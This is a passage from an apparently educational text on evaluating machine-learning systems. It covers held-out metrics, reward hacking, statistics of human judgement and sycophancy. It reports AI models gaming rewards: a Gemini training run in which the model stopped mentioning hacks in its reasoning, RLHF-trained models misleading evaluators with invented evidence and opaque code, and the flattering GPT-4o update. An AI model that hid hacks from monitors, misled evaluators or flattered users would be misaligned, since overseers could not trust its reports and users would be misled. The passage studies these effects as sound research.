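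The correction helped only slightly in the main test. This test measured how closely each metric's ranking of systems, and the statistical confidence in that ranking, matched those of human raters, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all comparisons involving the COMET-selected system, the corrected and uncorrected scores both reached 0.828. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised the figure from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 across all the comparisons. That figure may be optimistic because it is the best of many variants compared on the same human ratings.

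The correction has two built-in weaknesses. Its inputs are partly inflated when they share errors with COMET. And if a translation is better in a way that only COMET can detect, the correction wrongly lowers its score.

Replacing COMET with a held-out metric would not have worked better here. MetricX scored 0.822 on the same comparisons, and chrF only 0.596. Holding a metric out prevents the model from being optimised for it but doesn't make the metric more accurate, and an inaccurate metric can mislead more than one that optimisation has interfered with.

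### When word-overlap scores fall

"The letters found no buyer" and "Nobody bought the sign" describe the same outcome of the Yankee Stadium auction, but the only word they share is "the". If one is the reference, the other will score poorly on BLEU and chrF. The fall in BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21 could therefore mean that selecting by COMET produced worse translations, or equally good ones in less predictable wording.

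In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per passage and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. They used CometKiwi only for selection. Averaged over six pairs of widely used languages, BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) rose as the number of candidates increased to 16 to 32, then fell slightly.

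Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each model size. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 44.7 out of 100 for a single translation and 67.4 for the best of 1,024, slightly above the 67.1 for a single translation by a model with 32 billion parameters. The word-overlap metrics BLEU and chrF++ missed most of this improvement, and the smaller models never overtook the larger ones on either metric.

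Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, got a less favourable result when selecting from 128 Gemini 1.0 Pro translations per passage. Selecting by MetricX raised xCOMET-XXL, a metric related to COMET, from 82.3 to 85.5, but lowered sentence-level BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1. Human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and their ratings showed that selecting by a single metric was no better overall than greedy decoding. The researchers suggest that selecting this way may favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

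The two human evaluations may conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues started from a random sample of the model's output, while Kovacs and colleagues started from greedy decoding, which usually gives a better translation and so leaves less for selection to improve.

The best system in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation ranked the candidates by many metrics, including word-overlap ones, and kept the candidate with the best average rank. It was significantly better than greedy decoding. However, using all of those metrics for selection leaves human ratings as the main independent evidence.

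Sometimes word-overlap metrics are the only automatic metrics that show a problem. When Tan and colleagues translated from English to Icelandic, for which the models had seen much less text, BLEU and chrF++ dropped sharply as the number of candidates increased for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics rose steadily. The translations were full of words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and the learned metrics did not penalise these words.

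### Control scores for molecules

Renz and colleagues used a version of this method in 2019, in the same paper as their AddCarbon baseline, which scored well on a molecule benchmark. They examined generators that search for molecules with a desired property, such as activity against a particular protein. Testing each molecule in a laboratory is slow, so these generators maximise the prediction of a classifier trained on past measurements.

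Renz and colleagues split the measurements into two halves and trained three classifiers. They trained the first on one half and used its prediction as the optimisation score. The second, trained on the same half with a different random seed, gave the model control score. The third, trained on the other half, gave the data control score. They tracked all three scores during the search, but the generator received only the optimisation score.

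If the generator is finding features that make molecules active, all three scores should rise together. If the model control score lags, the generator is exploiting chance effects of one classifier's training. If the data control score lags further, the generator is also exploiting peculiarities of the half of the data used to train the first two classifiers. In the experiments, the optimisation score rose above the control scores.

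Classifiers trained on different halves of a small dataset can disagree about molecules known to be active even before optimisation, so the gap in scores after optimisation is best compared with that initial disagreement. All three classifiers also rely on the same kind of measurement and the same description of a molecule. An error in either would raise all the scores together, and none of the controls would reveal it.

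### Comparing methods at the same score

Held-out metrics are harder to interpret when they are used to compare training methods. After the same number of steps, a method that learns slowly will usually have damaged the held-out metrics less, simply because it has optimised less. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Explore or Converge?* by training every method to about the same optimised score before comparing the held-out metrics.

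They started with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and optimised it for an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive people will find a picture. They trained the model with each of seven methods until the score was close to 6.0, then compared the results on 12 other metrics. The table shows four methods and four of the metrics. LPIPS measures how different the images look from one another.

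| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.514 | – | 0.646 | 0.916 | 0.280 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 95.15 | 0.601 | 0.897 | 0.266 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 0.676 | 0.261 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 53.32 | 0.647 | 0.965 | 0.279 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 49.36 | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.278 |

Yan and colleagues' own method, SGPO, applies the aesthetic reward only in the middle of the process that turns noise into a picture. SGPO and TDPO had nearly the same aesthetic score, but TDPO's images were much less varied than the original model's, while SGPO's were slightly more varied. SGPO also came first or second on all 12 of the other metrics.

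The matching was only approximate. SGPO gained 0.453 points of aesthetic score and TDPO gained 0.558, which is 23% more, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap in variety. The ranking might also change at other scores, so Yan and colleagues compared the methods at a range of aesthetic scores. SGPO held up well until about 7, then also declined slightly.

SGPO uses an image-text model such as CLIP to decide when each stage begins and to adjust the reward in the middle stage, so the CLIP score is not fully held out for SGPO, although it is for a rival that never uses CLIP. In its last stage, SGPO also rewards images for staying close to the original model's output, which may help on any metric where the original model already did well. For a matched comparison to be fair, each metric should be held out to the same degree for every method.

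### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Developers can unintentionally optimise a model for a metric they meant only to track. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. This turned what the model wrote about shortcuts from a way of monitoring the model into a training signal.

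According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training. If that were the only measure, the model would seem to have improved. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

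If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. The model did not mention 11 of the original 100 and would not have mentioned 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned would therefore have fallen only from 89 to 80, far less than the 61% drop in terminology suggests.

In a comparison run, Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger runs. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is also a reason for anyone who keeps a list of metric roles to check what the grading program receives, since the written plan for this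 run would have shown nothing wrong.

### Choosing what to log

A held-out metric is useful when its errors differ from those of the optimised metric. The surest way to achieve this is to choose one with different training data and a different design. Metrics with unrelated names can still be closely related. PickScore and HPS, for example, are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices between images. Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting outputs by one metric tended to raise scores most on other metrics from the same family.

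Two accurate metrics should agree, so a high correlation between them is not in itself a fault. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 across individual translations, and part of that reflects real quality. The correlation that matters is the one that remains after removing the effect of quality. An evaluator with a few hundred human ratings can estimate it by putting the ratings and both metrics' scores on a common scale, subtracting the rating from each metric's score, and correlating the remainders. Noise in the ratings will make the remainders look more alike than they are, so averaging ratings from several people helps.

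Metrics that fail in different circumstances can also complement one another. BLEU undervalues good paraphrases, but it penalises a stray Chinese word in an Icelandic sentence, an error the learned metrics missed. Tan and colleagues reported both kinds of metric because neither would have been enough alone, and added human ratings for one language pair. It also makes sense to keep one accurate metric out of every decision until the end, even though it would be useful for choosing checkpoints.

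Some of the most useful metrics to log don't measure quality. Average output length is easy to record, and a sudden rise is often the first sign that a judge rewards length. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, for example, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques. Diversity is also useful to track because it can fall long before any single output looks wrong. The KL divergence from the starting model is useful for comparing two runs of the same method.

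None of these diagnostics should always rise or always fall. Longer answers may be more complete, and a model that has learned to follow instructions should produce less varied replies to a precise request. When a diagnostic changes suddenly, the developer should read what the model wrote at that checkpoint. Saving 20 random outputs at each checkpoint takes very little effort, and even a reader who knows no Icelandic would notice the Chinese characters.

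## Collecting human judgements and computing their uncertainty

Reading 20 saved outputs can reveal stray Chinese characters, but finding out whether people slightly prefer one model's writing to another's takes hundreds of judgements. The result also depends on how the evaluator collects them. Suppose a company wants to know whether people prefer summaries from the old or the new version of its summarising model.

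The company first has to choose the documents. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) drew five random subsets from each of 16 datasets in which people had rated several systems. In 14 of the 16, the ranking of the systems differed between subsets. Some of these differences were probably swaps between nearly equal systems, but a researcher who draws several subsets can still keep the most flattering one. The company can prevent this by fixing its sampling rule before anyone sees an output.

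Judges may interpret instructions differently than their author meant them. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher who had not worked with the community members applied the rubrics to images. Lacking that context, the researcher thought one criterion forbade all embellishment, which was stricter than its designer intended.

The question judges are asked also matters, because "Which is better?" mixes accuracy, usefulness and style. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked professional designers separate questions about AI-generated graphics. Their judgements of typography and layout accuracy showed roughly twice as much shared preference as those of colour harmony. But each question used different prompts, so the answers can't show whether the same image won on typography and lost on colour.

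Zhu and colleagues gave the image generators code names so that a company's reputation wouldn't influence the designers. A judge may still recognise a model by its style. Blind judgements also don't measure what people would choose if they knew a machine had made the work.

People may favour the output in one position, as some judge models do, so the sides need to be randomised for each comparison. This bias then cancels out on average. Shuffling the order of the comparisons keeps fatigue from affecting judgements of one model more than another.

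Judges need enough time. Zhu and colleagues showed the prompt alone for up to 20 seconds before the first pair of images, and advised designers to spend about two minutes on each evaluation.

### Scales, pairs and rankings

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation. Pairwise comparisons, numerical scores and Likert scales (such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") each appeared in just over a fifth of the papers, and rankings appeared in 3%.

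A rating scale can show whether a summary is good enough. If two models both average around 2 out of 5, both need work, whichever is ahead. But people use scales differently. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Riley and colleagues believe that some translators treated errors as major that others called minor. If a lenient rater receives most of one system's outputs, that system will look better than it is. They therefore recommend that the same rater see every system's output for a given input, and that all raters do equal amounts of work. They also recommend, less strongly, subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in harshness, but it also hides real differences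 in quality if one rater received worse outputs.

Pairwise comparison largely avoids the problem of some judges scoring more harshly than others, because every judge has to pick one of two outputs. It can also reveal differences too small to change a score out of 5. But it can't show whether either output is acceptable, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four systems to 190 for twenty.

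Ranking four outputs gives a result for all six pairs, but it doesn't show how far apart the outputs are. The six results also aren't independent, because a judge who puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. Ranking long texts is hard because the judge has to remember all of them. The company could ask people to choose between two summaries and then say whether each is good enough to use.

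### From wins to ratings

When there are more than two systems, evaluators often turn pairwise wins into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, as public leaderboards do. The model gives each system i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j)))

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time. Software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Rearranging the formula shows that the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds of winning, P/(1 − P). The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses the same difference in larger units:

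rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(P/(1 − P))

With a 60% win rate, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so the winner is about 70 points ahead.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that one scale of quality explains every choice. If people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its style, each 60% of the time, the model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair rather than 60%.

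Only differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. A poor system can therefore have a high rating if it has only faced worse ones.

### How many comparisons are enough?

If the new summariser wins 102 of 170 comparisons, its win rate is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/170), or about 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 53% to 67%. On the Elo scale, this interval corresponds to a lead of 18 to 126 points.

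It is better to work out the sample size before collecting any judgements. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. To detect a true win rate of p, as opposed to 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.55, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.418 = 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 gives about 28, and squaring that gives about 780 comparisons.

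The median study in Mei and colleagues' review had people judge 170 samples, and none of the papers used a power calculation to choose the number. If the samples were independent pairwise comparisons, a study of that size would have 80% power only when the true preference was about 61% or more. It would miss a true preference of 55% about three times in four, so its non-significant result is weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

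For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the whole study many times and count how often it detects the difference. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 transcription systems, with each participant making 30 comparisons. The simulations showed that the study needed at least 80 participants for 90% power, and 106 took part.

### Why repeated judgements count for less

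The company might get its 780 comparisons by asking 20 people to make 39 each. But someone who dislikes short summaries will keep choosing the longer one, so their thirty-ninth choice adds little information about what other people prefer. Repeated judgements of one document have a similar problem, because if the new model's summary of it contains a mistake, ten judges may all report that same mistake.

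The usual correction divides the number of judgements by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements in each group, such as all those by one person, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike judgements within a group are. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect for 39 comparisons per person is 1 + 38 × 0.05, or 2.9. The 780 comparisons are then equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and the smallest preference they can detect rises from 55% to about 58.5%.

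Asking the same people for more comparisons would not solve this. With k people, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 400 for 20 people. At 39 comparisons each, the company would need about 58 people to match 780 independent comparisons.

Even a small correlation between observations of the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *AMEL* (2026), a study of language-model judges, had 8,387 observations of 63 items, with an intraclass correlation of 0.066 within items. Correcting for this correlation reduced the effective sample size to about 870.

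Evaluators can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recomputing the result. The draws have to keep each group together, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used social-media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated two models and made one worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses. When the resampling ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy, compared with 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

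With a fixed budget, an evaluator has to choose between more items and more ratings of each. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item for translation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 can give more reproducible results. The advice differs partly because the goals do. If N items each receive K independent ratings, the variance of a system's average score is

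(variance between items)/N + (variance between ratings of the same item)/(N × K)

A fixed budget limits the total number of ratings, N × K, and so determines the second term. The first term shrinks as N grows, so one rating per item is best for estimating an average. However, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion on each item needs several ratings per item.

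Pandita and colleagues' toxicity results fit this explanation. Their most efficient designs used one rating per comment to compare accuracy, but 10 to 40 for three measures that compare the full spread of ratings. But on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, even comparing accuracy required 40 ratings per conversation. They defined the correct answer as the most common rating, which may be hard to identify reliably from a few ratings when people disagree.

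### What agreement statistics measure

Suppose two judges each decide whether 100 summaries are acceptable.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two judges each accept 90 of 100 summaries and agree on 90. If each accepted 90% at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each judge had accepted half the summaries and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.8. The lower figure reflects a real weakness, since both judges rejected only 5 of the 15 summaries that at least one of them rejected.

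Mei and colleagues' annotators agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice questions, yet kappa was almost the same for both (0.51 and 0.52), because guessing is more likely to produce agreement when there are only two options.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. The designers' rankings in Zhu and colleagues' study had an alpha of about 0.19. Using other preference datasets, the researchers found that the designers agreed about as much as people do on sushi or films, and less than people do on the quality of photograph-like images.

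Agreement can be better than chance and still too low to be useful. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) used five raters for each of 200 dialogues, which gave 80% power to detect an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06. At that correlation, even the average of five ratings would have a reliability of 5 × 0.06/(1 + 4 × 0.06), or 0.24.

### When more than one rating is defensible

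Some disagreement comes from carelessness or vague instructions, which evaluators can fix. The three psychiatrists, however, disagreed because they had different ideas of good care. One person may also find two ratings equally reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, "Nice work, genius" could be a sarcastic insult or a sincere compliment.

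Making people choose one rating hides whether they think another rating is also reasonable. Suppose 40 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 60 call it harmless. Each person may find only their own rating reasonable, or all 100 may find both ratings reasonable, with 60 leaning towards harmless. The votes are identical, but a moderator who removes whatever most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

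Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Evaluators can instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every rating that the rater considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, evaluators can't work out from forced choices how common each response set is unless the task has an option for each case where more than one rating is reasonable.

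This can change which judge model looks best. The researchers compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the models were measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30% less consistent with human decisions.

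The researchers simulated the human response sets in this comparison because the datasets contained only forced choices. They varied the chance that someone who had chosen one answer would also have accepted the other, over the range they had measured in the judge models. The 30% therefore shows how misleading forced choices could be, not their typical effect. When that chance was below about 20% to 30%, selecting judges with one measure that compares the full distribution of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets.

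Evaluators who have already collected forced choices don't need to start again. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items, then using them to correct the remaining forced choices, worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

### Expert and lay readers

Earlier studies of AI-generated fiction seemed to conflict. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which ordinary readers favoured the AI and two in which literary experts favoured the human writers. But the human writers differed between studies too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the readers.

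Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave both groups the same texts. They had 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

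The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 blind comparisons between a human and an AI excerpt, in random order and with each excerpt randomly assigned to a side. No writer judged their own work. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, a lenient limit since two full-length excerpts take several minutes to read. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

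| AI excerpt | Question | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's odds. Because one wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds. For the experts' judgements of the fine-tuned writing, the ratio is 1.87. Its square root is 1.37, which corresponds to the 58% in the table. Misreading 1.87 as the odds themselves would give 65%. The percentages for prompted excerpts come from the same conversion.

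Majority votes can also make a preference look stronger. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the same writers and excerpts and reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, meaning that at least two of three experts chose it. Individual experts chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time.

The experts agreed moderately on the quality of the prompted excerpts (kappa = 0.41), and the general readers agreed much less (kappa = 0.08). The general readers' overall preference for the AI was still statistically clear, because a group can have a small average preference even when individual tastes vary widely. In their written reasons, general readers often praised clarity and flow, while experts paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and particular lines. A publisher forecasting sales may therefore learn more from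 general readers, and the editor of a literary magazine may learn more from experts.

Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote just one excerpt, so their results depend on only 30 texts, however many judgements readers made. The main analysis accounts for repeated judgements by the same reader but not of the same excerpt, so its confidence intervals may be too narrow. Readers chose the AI's writing more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few unusually good excerpts don't explain the overall result. But that count combines the two groups, with seven general readers for every expert. The experts' 58% comes from 270 judgements, with a reported confidence interval of about 52% to 63%.

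## How outputs win approval without being better

Someone with three minutes to judge an answer about a long document can't check the whole answer, so they rely partly on how it looks. A detailed, well-organised and confident answer seems more likely to be right, as does one that agrees with what the judge already believes. Some of these cues are useful, because people who take care over a question usually write careful-looking answers. The cues become less useful when developers train a model on judges' approval, because a model can often learn to look careful more easily than to be right.

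Suppose judges have time to check only a quarter of the answers properly and approve any of the rest that look careful. Half the answers are right. Of the right answers, 80% look careful, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. The judges approve 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 57.5% overall. If training makes every answer look careful without making any more of them right, the judges approve all the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, and approval rises to 87.5%.

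In this example, making a careless-looking wrong answer look careful raises its chance of approval from 0 to 75%. Correcting it as well adds another 25 percentage points, so training on approval rewards appearance three times as much as correctness.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Length alone has a modest effect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 human comparisons between chatbot responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16, and some of that may be deserved, since longer responses can be more complete. Ansari and colleagues found a larger effect in judge models evaluating medical answers.

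Confidence and fluency are harder to separate from quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary excerpts, general readers often praised clarity and flow, and they liked the prompted AI writing far more than experts did. The effect of formatting, such as headings and bullet points, is easiest to estimate from public leaderboards, which collect very many votes.

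Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Researchers can test its effects more directly by instructing a chatbot to side with people or not. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point.

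Those conflicts were private, so nobody can say who was at fault. But another experiment, with 804 people, used written scenarios in which online readers had agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. Responses that sided with the narrator again scored 9% higher in quality. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

More agreement doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one given no special instructions, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's answers to factual questions. By the end, 81.9% of the accuracy-focused version's answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7%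 for the strongly sycophantic one.

Each of 200 people then talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-focused version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They rated neither sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. The accuracy test used different questions from the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, which people may have disliked more than the disagreement.

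*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that agreement raises ratings only up to a point. For personal and work conflicts, people rated neutral or affirmative responses higher than critical ones, but ratings fell again when responses were openly sycophantic. Training on such ratings would therefore favour agreement that people don't recognise as flattery.

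### Does training on approval mislead people?

Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have answer keys, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests.

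The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the 10 programming evaluators were students experienced in Python. They judged outputs from models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each output. They earned more for correct verdicts.

None of the training rewards used the full answer key. For reading, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

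After training, approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. The table shows the percentage-point rise in approval, the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the false-positive rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
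| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate rose by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs as the original model's. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, making more errors with the trained model. When training rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled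 people far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them, but was laid out so clearly that evaluators easily found the error.

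### What the training had left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the experiment's code and found that it cut each passage to a few hundred tokens during training on the reading task. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not check its answer. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

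Wen's team replied that they had intentionally limited the information, because human judges can't read everything either. But the original paper doesn't mention this, and the critics argue that developers would normally treat such truncation as a bug.

They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

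In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and the reasoning but reintroduced the missing-text problems. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text does explain why the model couldn't learn to answer. But in the original run accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, and this time it didn't. The critics' summary blames the original drop entirely on the missing text, which goes further than this run supports. Some of the difference must come from the newer model or from having it reason first.

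They did not correct the programming experiment or repeat the human study. The programming experiment's software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Chandna and colleagues presented the critique at ICLR in 2026, a year after the original paper appeared there. They say they are "not questioning the general claim" that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens in standard RLHF.

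The human results still show that people approved more wrong outputs after training, even though they had the full passage or could run the program. But the reading model had little chance to earn approval by being right, so the 24-point rise is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary training. The criticism applies less to the programming result because most problem descriptions were complete, but a wrong program could still earn the full reward by passing two simple tests.

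### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

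Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update in areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

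The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

The user trial could not have been an independent check on this reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use. Training had optimised for the ratings, and the other two measures probably share their weakness, since people who give a flattering answer a thumbs-up may also choose it over another or use the model more.

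OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before release. Neither account includes results showing how well these promised changes work.

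### Satisfied customers, misleading answers

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how RLHF affected bullshit in a simulated online shop. A customer who could see the prices of three products asked an assistant which had a particular feature. The assistant could see the product data, which sometimes did not mention the feature.

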